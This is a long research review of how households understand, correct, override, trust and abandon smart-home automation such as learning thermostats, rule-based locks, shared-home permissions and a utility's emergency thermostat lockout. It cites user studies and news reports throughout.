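A participant in Michigan corrected his thermostat with no understanding of how it learned. He saw in the energy record that his air conditioner was running ten or more hours a day. He raised the setpoint by one degree, and the running time fell to six or seven hours. The weather may also have changed, but unlike the Arizona developer, he could see roughly what his correction had done.

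Override rates are also harder to interpret when residents deliberately make fewer changes. A resident who puts up with a chilly evening because he doesn't want the thermostat to learn the wrong setting will look the same in a log as someone who is comfortable.

### Does living with a system help people understand it?

Experience seems to correct some beliefs and leave others unchanged. *How it Works* (Tullio, Dey and colleagues, 2007) tested this in an office by comparing people's explanations of a system with how it actually worked, which the researchers knew because they had built it. The system predicted whether each of four managers could be interrupted and showed the prediction on a screen outside the manager's door, on a scale from red to green. It based its predictions on three months of records from software on the managers' computers, which had asked them every hour how interruptible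 they were and recorded sounds, typing and other activity.

Eight people who worked for the managers took part for six weeks. None knew anything about programming or machine learning. The researchers interviewed them once beforehand and about once a week after that. They asked what the system could sense and how it turned this into a color.

People correctly named about two sensors on average in both the first and last weeks, but by the last week they had dropped many of their wrong guesses. They ruled sensors out by watching the screen and considering what was plausible, and neither method was reliable. One person ruled out cameras for being "too Big Brother", which happened to be right. Another had a conversation in her manager's office, saw that the color stayed the same, and wrongly concluded that the system didn't use sound.

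The participants' broader explanations hardly changed. One participant believed throughout that the manager set the color by remote control. When the screen was red but the manager was free, the participant supposed the manager had finished her work and forgotten to press the button. A mental model is very hard to correct through experience when the person holding it can explain away a mistake like this. The Texas optometrist's first theory was hard to correct for the same reason, since each time Auto-Away failed to turn on, he could take it as more evidence that he had taught it not to.

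Tullio and colleagues also showed half of the participants up to three inputs that had most influenced the current prediction, such as keyboard activity. This made no measurable difference to their understanding. The participant who believed in the remote control saw these lists but took them to be the manager's justification for the color she had chosen, which shows how someone can fit a correct explanation into an incorrect theory. With four people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect, so explanations may still help.

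Still, three of the eight participants described something close to the system's actual method, which was to compare current activity with past patterns. People with no technical training can evidently get that far. The participants also had little reason to try harder, since they could follow or ignore the screen but not change its behavior, whereas someone whose bedroom is too cold has a stronger motive to find out why.

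In *The Internet of What?*, Page, Bahirat and colleagues (2018) interviewed 19 young adults and a parent of each, and found that few clearly understood what internet-connected devices were, even among those who owned them. People who share a device may also disagree about what it does, which *You, Me, and IoT* (2020) attributes partly to insufficient and unclear documentation.

### People can misread their own rules

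Automation that doesn't learn can also confuse people. Many smart homes let residents write simple rules in the form "if this happens, do that". These rules ought to be easier to predict, because they don't change by themselves and residents can read them at any time.

Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, found that people often don't understand automation well enough to correct it. They distinguished events, which happen at a particular moment, such as the front door opening, from states, which last, such as the door being open. They also distinguished actions that end immediately from those that continue. In two studies, people interpreted the same rules inconsistently and made mistakes when writing rules to produce a particular behavior.

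Suppose a resident writes the rule "If someone is home, heat the house to 70°F" and later turns the heating down to 66°F while she is home. If the software treats the condition as an event, the rule ran once, when she arrived, and the house will stay at 66°F. If it treats the condition as a state, the rule applies for as long as she is home, and the heating may soon return to 70°F. Although she wrote the rule, she can't tell from its wording whether her override will last.

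Clearer wording might help, but the evidence conflicts. Zancanaro et al. (2022) suggest that using "when" for events and "while" for states helps people tell them apart. *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* found that people liked these words but that "when" might be no clearer than "if". Zancanaro et al. also found some evidence that telling people how the software evaluates a rule helps them spot rules that won't work as intended. This is more encouraging than the office screen result, perhaps because the explanation covers the whole process and not just the inputs.

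Rules become harder to predict when several control the same device. Zave, Cheung and Yarosh (2015), in *Toward User-Centric Feature Composition for the Internet of Things*, designed a front-door lock with four features. From highest to lowest priority, they were:

1. A keypad that locks or unlocks the door on request, with the request lasting one minute.
2. An intruder defense that keeps the door locked while sensors detect someone behind the house.
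3. Hands-free entry, which unlocks the door for three minutes when a resident's car arrives.
4. A night lock, which keeps the door locked during set hours.

If two features conflict, the one with the higher priority wins. If no feature is asking for anything, the lock stays as it is.

Each rule is easy to follow, but people struggled with the combination. Yarosh's *87% of People Got This Question about Their Door Lock Wrong!* describes a study of such a lock. Participants had to imagine driving home with a car full of shopping and say whether the door was locked five minutes after they arrived, while they were still carrying bags inside. Under the rules above, the door is unlocked in the daytime. Hands-free entry expired after three minutes, but no rule has locked the door since. At night it would be locked, because the night lock takes over as soon as hands-free entry expires.

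Yarosh reports that 87% of people got this question wrong and nobody in the study answered every question correctly. She thinks people expect a smart lock to err on the side of staying locked. Someone with that expectation could carry in the last bag, go out to the back garden and leave the front door unlocked. They would have no reason to use the keypad, since they wouldn't know there was anything to correct.

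The results of the earlier pilot by Zave and colleagues seem more reassuring. Twenty employees of a large US company read a 350-word manual for the lock and then answered questions about 20 situations. They got 88% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and their occupations and experience with technology made little difference. But few people will have just read the manual when their lock does something unexpected. Even with that preparation, participants misjudged the state of the front door in more than two of the 20 situations on average. Zave and colleagues found that people relied on several simple models of the lock, each of which worked only some of the time.

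When the researchers asked participants how they would explain the lock to a guest staying for a week, the most common answer was that the keypad always works. A guest who knows only that can always lock or unlock the door, but can't predict what it will do and so still has to check it.

### Correcting a home run by a language model

In *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation*, Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe IoTGPT, a system they built that controls a smart home using a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A resident might tell it to "make the bedroom ready for sleep". The model divides this request into smaller tasks, such as adjusting the air conditioner and dimming a lamp, and turns each one into commands for the devices. It then sets the temperature and brightness using the resident's stored preferences. The resident can review and change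 the plan before anything runs.

This gives people more information than the first Nest did, because they can see what the system proposes before it acts. In principle, they can also use ordinary language to make requests that a dial can't express, such as "cooler than usual, but only while my daughter is here". Whether a system correctly applies the condition about the daughter depends on how it stores the request.

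Correcting one device can also affect others. In IoTGPT, a resident's changes to a plan update both the stored tasks and a profile of the resident's preferences. The profile records general properties, such as how cool the person likes a room, rather than settings for one device, and keeps them separately for different situations, such as sleeping and exercising. If the system learns from the air conditioner that "cool" means about 72°F, it can later use this to set a fan's speed. This is convenient if the resident meant the change as a general preference. But if the change was for a guest, the system may wrongly apply it to another device in response to a differently worded request, and the resident may have trouble tracing the mistake back to the original correction.

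The 15 people who tested Yu and colleagues' system found it less mentally demanding, easier to use, and better at adapting to them than existing approaches. However, a person can get these benefits without being able to predict what their next correction will change.

Trial and error may also be less informative in a home run by a language model. The office workers in Tullio's study built their theories by watching how the display responded, and the Nest owners did the same with their schedules. Yu and colleagues note that a language model can divide the same instruction into different tasks on different occasions. IoTGPT reduces this variation by reusing stored tasks. Without such a measure, a resident who tries a correction and sees a different result could credit the correction when the model's inconsistency caused the change.

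## What makes people stop trusting or abandon home automation?

People sometimes give up on home automation because it overrides their choices, but also because it is complicated, costs too much to maintain, or isn't very useful. In the longest studies of people living with these systems, few households rejected them completely. More often, they fell back on the simplest features or stopped checking what the automation was doing.

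### Trust and reliance

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. Reliance is a behavior, so it can exist without trust, and trust can exist without it. Someone may trust a thermostat's schedule but run the heating by hand because programming is a nuisance, or distrust the software but leave it on because they can't find the setting.

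In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described two ways people go wrong in relying on automation. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to miss failures. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, often because of false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the potential benefit.

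Turning off a feature isn't always disuse in this sense, because the feature may not have been worth keeping. The ecobee price feature in Ontario saved so little that one miserable afternoon a month could be reason enough to turn it off.

Lee and See reviewed experiments on how faults affect trust, most of which used simplified simulations of real equipment. Trust fell after a fault and recovered gradually once the automation worked again. Operators lost trust in the faulty controller but not in similar ones that worked independently. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error, probably because people can compensate for a constant error. Someone whose bedroom is always 2°F colder than the thermostat's reading can set the thermostat 2°F higher, but no fixed adjustment can correct for an occupancy sensor that fails on some afternoons and not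 others.

People also rely less on automation they distrust when they are confident they can do the job themselves. In one study, errors by a car navigation aid reduced drivers' trust more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. The same may be true of home heating, since nearly everyone thinks they can run a thermostat by hand.

### Why disabling is cruder than correcting

Suppose a thermostat turns the heating down on 20 days a month when the house is empty, and on two other days when someone is home. If the resident corrects the two mistakes, she keeps the savings from the other 20 days, which she would lose by disabling the feature.

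Someone who turns a feature off also loses the chance to find out whether it has improved. If a software update fixed the sensor, she wouldn't see that the feature no longer needed correcting, so she would have no reason to turn it back on.

Lee and See describe this as a loop, in which people don't use automation they distrust and so don't learn when it has become reliable. They suggest this is one reason trust didn't fully recover in an experiment after the automation improved. The problem is worst with automation that acts directly, such as a controller that runs a pump. People can ignore the advice of a system that only gives information and still judge how good it is. A resident could do this with a thermostat that only suggested changes.

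Disabling the automation may still be the best option when people can't fix the underlying problem. For example, the Arizona developer in Yang and Newman's study couldn't fix the problem with his Nest's occupancy sensor.

### Nest owners stopped checking, but kept adjusting

*Making Sustainability Sustainable* (Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, 2014) compared Nest owners with people who had conventional thermostats. Sixteen people with conventional thermostats, half manual and half programmable, kept diaries for three weeks in fall 2011. The researchers reanalyzed the Nest owners' interviews and diaries from the earlier study. They also interviewed 15 people from nine of the original 19 households in August and September 2013, 12 to 21 months after installation.

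The people with conventional thermostats gave them little thought. One man often waited up to two hours for his house to cool because he had never bothered to learn what the program button did. A woman with a programmable thermostat changed its schedule twice a year, before winter and summer.

The Nest owners were much more attentive at first. One had owned a programmable thermostat for four years without programming it, but found adjusting the Nest's schedule "almost a game". Others didn't fully trust the software's learning, which led them to supervise it more closely rather than give it up. One man began monitoring how the software changed his schedule after he found odd entries in it. Another looked every now and then "to see if it has added something crazy in there".

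This attention faded. By the follow-up, many couldn't remember when they had last looked at their schedule or energy record, and many had stopped at least six months earlier. Only two people explicitly said they still paid attention to save energy. Some said the novelty had worn off. The schedules had also settled, so there were fewer surprises to investigate. One man said his Nest was "almost working too well" for him to think about it.

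Most interviewees still changed the temperature by hand. So a log of their overrides could look much the same in the second year as in the first, even though they no longer knew what their thermostats did while they were out.

### Mistakes nobody was home to notice

In the follow-up interviews, Yang and colleagues asked people to look at their current schedules and energy records. People in four of the nine households discovered that their thermostat was not doing what they had thought.

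- One man normally let his empty house reach 85°F before the air conditioner started. When he went away for a weekend, he set the Nest to "Away", which had its own limit of 80°F. He thought it had been at 80°F since he installed the thermostat about a year earlier.
- Another man had checked his phone after leaving home on a Friday and seen that the Nest was in Away mode. He assumed it would stay that way all weekend, but the system later started cooling the empty house.
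- A woman believed that the couple's two Nests sensed when they were home and knew what temperature they wanted. Her husband found that one of the two had no schedule at all, although its learning feature was on.
- A second woman learned that her system had been running while she was out. She said she might start checking it before leaving for the day, then admitted that she wouldn't.

None of these problems had made anyone uncomfortable enough to investigate. A household could therefore stop trusting a feature after a few mistakes that made the house too cold, but keep trusting another that wasted energy every weekend.

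Some people's trust in their thermostat had little to do with how well it worked. One man hadn't checked its schedule or energy record for about a year. "I assume that it's doing its job, but I don't really know," he said. He trusted it because it was computerized and fancy and lit up when he put his hand near it.

Laboratory research suggests that people find it hard to keep watching automation closely. Lee and See describe experiments in which people overlooked failures in highly reliable automation when they also had other tasks. Experienced pilots did the same, even when faults were infrequent. When monitoring was their only task, people caught almost all the failures. At home, people always have other things to do besides watching a thermostat. In a flight simulation, people who took over the monitoring by hand for ten minutes were substantially better at detecting failures afterward,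 but few households would want to run their heating by hand for practice.

One look at the energy record at the start of summer would probably have caught the 80°F setting, and fixing it would have prevented the same waste on every later trip in hot weather. Studying the record every day wouldn't be worth most people's time.

Nine households are too few to show how common such mistakes are. But *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026), a study of security advice for owners of connected devices, cites earlier research showing that owners are often reluctant to change settings after installation, as these households were.

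### Ten British homes over nine months

*Learning to live in a smart home* (Hargreaves, Wilson and Hauxwell-Baldwin, 2017) gives the fullest account of how households adapt to home automation or reject it. It covers ten households in Loughborough, England, during a nine-month trial, including retired people, couples and families with children. Only one participant described themselves as an early adopter.

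The researchers fitted each home with two or three systems. One controlled individual radiators and came with door, window and motion sensors. Another controlled four appliances through smart plugs. The third let residents control heating and hot water from a phone, and worked with the boilers in eight of the homes. The researchers interviewed residents before installation, within two months after it (except in one home), and again six to nine months after it.

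Several participants largely ignored the equipment at first, sometimes for months. Some were waiting for winter, while others didn't know what to use it for or had no time to learn. Once they started, their use generally became simpler. Most began checking the door and window sensors less regularly, and most stopped using timers to switch lights on while they were away. Two households went back to controlling everything by hand.

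By the end, three households had settled in with the equipment, five used it irregularly and often disliked it, and two had rejected it. Even the first three had little interest in the advanced features. They mostly used heating schedules and checked the lights, doors or radiators remotely. When the heating app briefly malfunctioned, a woman in one of these households said they were "a bit lost without it". Among the irregular users, a retired woman said that the equipment had nearly been thrown out, but she had refused to be "beaten by technology".

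In the two households that rejected the equipment, people complained that it had overruled them. One woman, Louise, who was trying to override the automation, said that "the computer would override what you wanted to be happening in the room".

However, sometimes another person in the home was responsible, not the computer. Louise once switched something to manual control and changed it. Henry, who lived with her, then went online and switched it back to automatic, and neither knew what the other was doing. A log could correctly record that the automation had followed an instruction, but Louise would have thought the system had overridden her change on its own.

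It is also hard to tell how much being overruled contributed to the rejection. Neither household had much interest in technology, and their members did not regularly use computers or smartphones when the trial began. They also found the equipment too complicated and of little benefit. They might have given it up even if it had never overruled them, or tolerated being overruled if they had found it useful.

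An earlier study suggests that practical difficulties affect committed owners too. For *Home Automation in the Wild* (2011), Brush, Lee and colleagues visited 14 households with home automation and asked about their long-term experience. They identified four barriers to wider adoption: the cost of ownership, inflexibility, difficulty managing the system, and difficulty making it secure. Loss of trust is not one of them, although an inflexible system probably gives people fewer ways to correct a mistake.

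### Does one mistake lead to the next step?

There is some evidence that after an automation makes a mistake, residents start checking it, find workarounds, disable the feature, or remove the device. None of these studies followed a household through all of these steps, so they don't show whether people lose trust in a fixed order.

The evidence is strongest for the first two steps. Several Nest owners began watching their schedules after the software added changes they hadn't meant to be permanent. Others worked around the thermostat's learning feature by making fewer adjustments or entering the schedule themselves.

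Disabling features is less well documented. The Arizona developer turned the feature off first and spent the next six hours checking, which wasn't the expected order. In Ontario, people switched off ecobee's energy-saving package on 7% of thermostats, but the logs don't show whether a mistake was the reason.

The evidence on removal comes from very few cases. One Nest owner was considering removing his thermostat after it learned the wrong temperature. Hargreaves and colleagues report that two households abandoned their systems, but they don't describe anyone first checking the automation, then working around it, then disabling it.

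People can also stop at any point or go back. Most Nest owners in the follow-up had moved from checking to not checking, without disabling anything. Many of the British households stopped using features because they were too much trouble or had no obvious purpose, and neither reason need involve a mistake.

### How many people give up?

For *Why We Use and Abandon Smart Devices*, Koehler, Lazar and colleagues (2015) let 17 people recruited at a technology company spend up to $1,000 each on smart devices that would help them reach a personal goal. Within two months, the participants had abandoned almost 80% of the devices, partly because the data weren't useful and the devices took too much work to maintain. Most were health and fitness gadgets, such as activity trackers, which people had to remember to wear, so this result can't be applied to thermostats or smart locks.

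In *An Exploratory Study for Understanding Reasons of (Not-)Using Internet of Things*, Garg and Kim (2018) surveyed people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk about devices they had chosen to adopt, and received 489 valid responses. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's separate counts for several kinds of use, and one person could appear in more than one row.

| Use and typical devices | Had stopped | Still using | Share who had stopped |
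|---|---|---|---|
| Automation (thermostats, plugs, blinds, energy monitors, voice assistants) | 12 | 45 | 21% |
| Connected home (doorbells, locks, garage door openers, smoke alarms) | 16 | 82 | 16% |
| Security (cameras, locks, smartwatches) | 17 | 59 | 22% |
| Health and wellbeing (activity trackers, smartwatches, scales) | 108 | 254 | 30% |

About one in five home automation users in the survey said they had stopped using it, compared with almost one in three users of health devices. People had owned their devices for different lengths of time, so these are not annual rates. The home automation figure covers only 57 people and combines thermostats with voice assistants. The survey predates voice assistants rebuilt on language models, so its results don't show whether people are more or less likely to keep using those.

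"Stopped using" also means different things for different devices. Someone can abandon an activity tracker by leaving it in a drawer, but a thermostat keeps running until someone disables or replaces it. One participant liked that a device "functioned by default after installing it once". A person who has lost interest in a thermostat could therefore still count as a user, which may explain part of the gap between home and health devices.

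Garg and Kim also asked why people had stopped using their devices. Across all devices, 72 responses mentioned problems with the device itself, such as discomfort or too many features, and 57 mentioned the money, time or effort needed to keep it going. Another 43 mentioned lost motivation, 34 mentioned too much or poor information, and 32 mentioned privacy, always alongside another reason. Most of these people were talking about health and fitness devices, so the numbers are a poor guide to why people give up thermostats.

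Manufacturers tend to report how much people use their products, but frequent use doesn't necessarily mean that people are satisfied. People may touch a thermostat often because it keeps getting the temperature wrong, or rarely because they are happy with it. According to MIT Technology Review's *EmTech* (2014), the Nest executive Yoky Matsuoka said that users touched their thermostats an average of 1.6 times a day. Matsuoka contrasted these users with a man who couldn't say what kind of thermostat he had, and assumed that people don't use a thermostat they dislike. The average also doesn't show how many people had taken their Nest off the wall.

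### The households missing from the logs

Device logs usually cover only people who still have the device. If people who dislike the automation are the most likely to get rid of it, the override rate among the remaining users will understate how many people rejected the automation.

Suppose 100 households join a program in which a utility adjusts their thermostats. Twenty of them dislike it and override half of all events, while the other 80 override one event in 20. In the first summer, the override rate is 14%. Over the winter, the 20 unhappy households leave, and in the second summer the rate falls to 5%, even though the remaining households override as often as before. A utility that looks only at the override rate could wrongly conclude that its customers have got used to the program.

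Dropout can also bias the override rate upward, if the people who leave are the ones who never touched their thermostats. To tell which way the rate is biased, researchers would need to know how often people overrode the system before they left.

Interviews have a similar problem. Yang and colleagues' follow-up left out ten of the original 19 households, and some of the missing owners may have disliked or removed their Nests. One household dropped out of the British trial, leaving 20. Hargreaves and colleagues also warn that some of the five less committed households may have kept using the equipment only because they were in a study, which would make rejection look rarer than it is among ordinary customers.

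A utility or manufacturer could reduce the problem by tracking every household that started, including those that later quit. In the example, it would report a 5% override rate for the second summer and add that 20 of the original 100 households had quit. It would still have to ask those 20 why they quit, since some may have moved.

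## Who in the home can override, and can the power be taken away?

In a shared smart home, the person who installed the equipment can usually override more of it than the other residents can. They may be able to press a wall button, but changing a rule can require an account, an app or knowledge that only the installer has. Even the installer can lose control if a utility locks the thermostat or a company's servers go down.

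### How the installer ends up in charge

Geeng and Roesner (2019), in *Who's In Control?*, studied 18 people in shared smart homes and used the term "smart home driver" for whoever wanted the devices in the first place. Urquhart and Chen (2020), in *On the Principle of Accountability*, report that drivers were usually men and took more interest in learning about the devices, and that other residents relied on them to change things. Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, called the drivers "pilots" and the other residents "passengers". Their survey and interviews suggest that this arrangement is common in shared homes. The homes reflected the pilots' values, which made it harder for passengers to fit the devices into their daily lives.

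One person can end up in control of a smart home without anyone intending it. Suppose a man puts smart lights in the apartment he shares with his girlfriend. He creates the account, so he is its administrator, and installs the app on his own phone. He also writes the rules, so only he knows why the hall light goes off at eleven. He hasn't refused her anything, but if the light goes off while she is looking for her keys, she can't change the rule without his help.

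The software can widen the gap. Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, point out that Samsung's SmartThings, a popular platform for running devices of different brands, then had only one level of access, so an administrator could give other residents either full administrative powers or no account. The slides for *Control in Context* (Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people navigate the different ways of controlling a smart home, quote a participant who said that his wife couldn't change a routine if he added it in the app for his Tapo devices. Another participant had to relearn how to set a routine every time, so even people with full access may not know how to use it.

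The more devices a home has, the more the other residents would have to learn. For *User Perceptions and Experiences with Smart Homes*, Schulz, Youssef and colleagues (2024) asked 35 people from 16 shared homes to mark their smart devices on a floor plan. The totals ranged from 11 to 57, and some people later said the real number was much higher.

*Resisting or Embracing the Smart Home?*, a Danish thesis based on interviews with 26 people in 15 households, also found that men did most of the installing and managing. But in two of the seven households that Zeng and Roesner studied, a woman decided what her husband or children could change.

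### Asking, using the switch, or putting up with it

Schulz and colleagues describe earlier interviews with people whose partners had set up a smart home as a hobby. At first, these people mostly dealt with the system when it disrupted their routines. Then they began to watch what the devices did, complain to their partners and collect ideas for improvements. They could get a lasting fix only if their partner agreed with the complaint and found time to deal with it.

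In other homes, different people set up and adjust the automation. *You Can't Just Automate It* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on visits to 21 Taiwanese families and conversations with 46 people, half of them children aged 7 to 12. Fathers more often set up the technology, while mothers more often adjusted it as circumstances changed. Ten fathers had put the air conditioner in a child's bedroom on an automatic schedule.

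A father whom the researchers call Brandon set up a schedule for his daughter Emma's room. Emma doesn't fall asleep at the same time every night, so her mother, Ashley, waits until Emma is asleep and activates the automatic shutoff by hand. Ashley often forgets, and the next morning Brandon messages her that the air conditioner is still running. In another family, a girl noticed within five minutes when her air conditioner shut off and started crying. Her mother adjusted it around the times the girl actually woke.

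Someone without an account can still use a wall switch, but this may disrupt the automation for everyone else. Isabella, a girl in the Taiwanese study, lives in a home that runs its air conditioning on schedules. Her grandmother doesn't speak English and prefers physical switches, so she turns things on and off by hand when she visits. Sometimes she switches off the air conditioner, which stops its schedule from working, and the family doesn't find out until the room gets hot.

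People can also get around a setting without using the controls. A mother named Angela kept the air conditioning at 27°C (81°F) to save energy. She thought her children still felt hot, because they went to their father's room, which he kept at about 22°C (72°F). The children didn't change a setpoint, so a thermostat log would not count this as an override.

### When one person's override is another's unwanted change

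Brandon and Ashley also disagreed about hot water. Brandon limited the water heater to 42°C (108°F), because hotter water lost heat in the pipes and he then had to mix it with cold. In winter, Ashley raised the limit to 50°C (122°F). Brandon would find the water too hot at his next shower and lower the limit again. Ashley sometimes discovered this only after she had undressed. She felt he didn't respect her preference, but she eventually gave in and got used to adjusting the heater before each shower.

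After each of these overrides, the heater did what the last person wanted. The couple wanted different temperatures, but someone who only counted the overrides might blame a badly chosen setting. A compromise of 46°C could have annoyed them both. The 42°C setting is also more restrictive, because Ashley can't get a hotter shower, whereas Brandon can add cold water when the heater is set to 50°C. A higher limit would leave both of them with a choice, though it would use more gas.

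Remote control makes such disputes harder to recognize. Urquhart and Chen cite an example from Geeng and Roesner's study in which some roommates controlled the temperature through an app that others in the home didn't use. A roommate without the app could notice that the room had gotten colder without knowing that anyone had changed the setting. Zeng and Roesner note that it can be difficult or impossible to tell whether a change came from another resident, a legitimate automation or a faulty one. Similarly, in the British home, Louise blamed the computer after Henry switched a device back to automatic.

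*Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) cites work by McKay and Miller on domestic abusers who used smart devices to control the temperature, hot water and lighting. According to Zeng and Roesner, abusers have also disguised remote control as automatic behavior, so a victim may not know that a person changed the setting. Even a victim who can turn the heat back up has little control if the abuser can keep turning it down remotely. Zeng and Roesner warn that permissions designed to let parents restrict their children could also help an abuser restrict a partner.

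### Do households use finer permissions?

Zeng and Roesner built an app with more flexible permissions and tested it with 19 people in seven Seattle-area households. Each household used it for three to four weeks between October 2018 and January 2019. An administrator could:

- give each resident the role of administrator, child or guest;
- let someone control a device only when they were at home or near it;
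- let a restricted person use a device when an authorized person was nearby;
- let a restricted person ask for access, which sent a request to someone with more privileges.

Participants could think of many uses for these controls. One woman wanted her nanny to be able to control the lights while at work but not from the nanny's own home. Yet most households tried the controls for a few days and then settled on the least restrictive settings. Only one household kept any limits on using devices. Its three roommates could not control the lights in one another's bedrooms, and none of them tried to get around this.

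The most common reason for not using the controls was trust. People also cared more about being able to turn off a light after leaving home than about the possibility that someone would misuse remote access. One participant said they needed to turn off forgotten lights more often than they needed to restrict each other.

Complexity also put people off. At first, each device had three location settings that applied to everyone. Two participants wanted to set these separately for each person, so the researchers changed the app, which gave a family of four 12 options for every device. A permission system meant to reduce inequality in the household can increase it by becoming so detailed that only the most technical member can operate it.

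The results don't show that permissions are useless. Zeng and Roesner deliberately excluded abusive households and recruited through Facebook ads aimed at people interested in smart homes. Many of the devices in the study were lights, which participants didn't consider sensitive enough to restrict. The researchers also helped participants add other household members to the app, so sharing control was probably easier in the study than it usually is.

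Even with this help, some people had less access than others. The woman who wanted limits for her nanny never added the nanny to the app, because it seemed like too much effort. She also gave her husband child-level privileges after he caused confusion by accidentally pairing some devices several times. He could no longer change the rooms or access rules in the app, and he struggled to remember which of the home's 14 devices had restrictions.

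In another household, a woman didn't feel able to add her mother-in-law without the researchers' guidance. The mother-in-law instead used an Amazon Echo smart speaker, which let her control the devices without an account. This was convenient, but it bypassed the permissions, since the speaker would also follow commands from a child or a guest.

### Guests, tenants and domestic workers

Someone who lives or works in another person's home may know how to override a device but not feel free to do so. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026), a study of smart homes in Jordan, reports that in 2022 employers and heads of household decided which devices entered the home and how people used them. Domestic workers, particularly migrant women, depended on their employers financially and had limited legal protection. A nanny in that position might put up with a hot room, even with an unlocked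 thermostat within reach, because changing the temperature could annoy her employer.

*These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in the UK, cites research showing that whoever installs a device generally sets the terms of its use. It also cites research showing that some people in shared homes respond to privacy problems by avoiding the device, while others resign themselves to it, depending partly on whether the problem involves another resident or an outside company. People may respond to unwanted automation in the same ways, but the research on domestic workers deals more with cameras and surveillance than with heating or lights. It offers little evidence of how often these workers override anything.

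Hong and colleagues cite research on rented homes in which residents lived with technology they had not installed and could not fully control. The landlord may be the only person who can change an account, even though the tenant has to live with its settings.

People outside the home sometimes have more access than those inside. *Smart Home beyond the Home* surveyed 163 device owners and found that 47.8% shared at least one device with someone outside their home. Urquhart and Chen report that people who shared devices this way often gave full access. A neighbor with an app could then turn down the heating while a babysitter in the house has no account.

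### The day Xcel locked the thermostats

On August 30, 2022, about 22,000 customers of the utility Xcel Energy in Colorado could not change their thermostats for several hours. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that outdoor temperatures were in the 90s Fahrenheit and that people were using their air conditioners heavily. An unexpected outage in Pueblo had also reduced the power supply.

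The customers had joined a voluntary program called AC Rewards, which let Xcel adjust their thermostats. They received $100 for enrolling and $25 a year. They could normally override the company's adjustments, but not during an energy emergency, according to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022). KNSI (2022) reported that roughly 45,600 customers had enrolled, so the lock affected almost half of them.

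Tony Talarico was trying to cool his partner's house in Arvada when a message said that an energy emergency had locked the temperature. The setpoint stayed at 78°F or 79°F. He had seen similar messages before and had always been able to override them, but this time he couldn't, even from the thermostat on the wall.

Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, told Denver7 that customers had chosen to join and had agreed to give up some control. Talarico said he had no idea that Xcel could lock him out. Both statements may be true. This was the first lockout in the program's six years, so customers had learned that the override worked and could easily have missed a condition in the agreement. Whoever enrolled the Arvada house had also agreed on behalf of everyone else in it, including any visitors.

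There is a reasonable argument for such a lock, because people override utility events more on hot days, when the grid most needs the savings. If the alternative is a blackout, a few hours at 79°F is milder, and a blackout would also affect people who never took the $100. Romine described the program as uncomfortable for a short time but helpful to everybody.

A utility can't tell from a thermostat whether someone in the house is ill. Some customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F. An air conditioner set to 79°F should start cooling well before the house reaches that temperature, so in those homes either the locked setpoint was higher or the air conditioner couldn't keep up. Anyone endangered by that heat needed an exception or another way to stay cool. In Denver7's report, Romine defended the program but announced no changes to it.

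### When the app can't reach the device

A thermostat usually has at least two override controls, the app and the buttons on the device. The app often sends commands through the manufacturer's server and the home's internet connection, so it may stop working if either fails, although some products can also take commands over the home network. The buttons work without the server unless the manufacturer has designed them to need it.

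| What has gone wrong | Can the person override from a phone? | Can they override at the device? |
|---|---|---|
| They don't have an account | No | Usually, if the device has its own controls |
| The internet connection or the company's server is down | Often not | Usually, if the device has its own controls |
| The manufacturer has ended app support | Often not | Often for a thermostat, but not for a device that needs the app |
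| The utility has locked the thermostat, as in Colorado | No | No |

When the connection fails, people can use physical controls instead, but only if someone is at home and the product has them. A woman who remembers on the way to the airport that she left the heating at 72°F can't reach the thermostat in her hallway. A lock that works only through an app may leave its owner outside during an outage, when a key would still open an ordinary lock.

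An outage is temporary, but a manufacturer can also withdraw app control permanently. thinkbroadband notes that some devices, such as thermostats, may still work in "dumb" mode, while others, such as a Ring doorbell, would be useless without app support. The thermostat's owner could still turn up the heat in her living room, but she could no longer check on an empty house and correct the temperature from elsewhere, which may be why she bought a smart thermostat.

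According to Urquhart and Chen, Geeng and Roesner recommend that smart devices include mechanical controls for basic functions such as switching on and off. These controls would help the roommate without the app and the owner whose internet is down. They would have helped Talarico only if Xcel couldn't have locked them too.

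## Which designs give people more effective control?

The most promising design tested in homes proposes a specific change, estimates its effects, and makes the change only if someone accepts it. In a small trial in Virginia, homes with such a system saved more energy than homes with a thermostat that set its own schedule. British trials of heating and electricity software suggest that people differ in how much they want to delegate, and that a system that learns from people doesn't necessarily save them work.

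### One email in August

ThermoCoach is software that suggests thermostat schedules by email. Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, in *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?*, describe a 12-week trial of it in 2014. The team distributed more than 27,000 flyers and door hangers, and 36 households completed the interviews. Each had a Nest thermostat, motion sensors, and Bluetooth tags for sensing who was home. Everyone also got Nest's monthly energy report. The researchers divided the homes into three groups:

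- **Manual:** Residents programmed the Nest themselves, with its automation off.
- **Automatic:** Residents left the Nest's schedule learning and Auto-Away on.
- **Coached:** Residents of these 13 homes also programmed the Nest themselves, but in August they received one email with suggested schedules.

To write the suggestions, ThermoCoach used six weeks of sensor data to estimate how likely someone was to be home at each time of day. The suggested schedules kept the household's usual temperatures but let the house get warmer, typically by 4°F or 8°F, when it was probably empty. The email showed the current schedule beside three alternatives.

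| Option | Projected energy saving | Predicted effect on comfort |
|---|---|---|
| High Comfort | 5% | "Barely change" |
| Energy Saver | 7% | "May decrease slightly" |
| Super Energy Saver | 10% | "Will decrease" |

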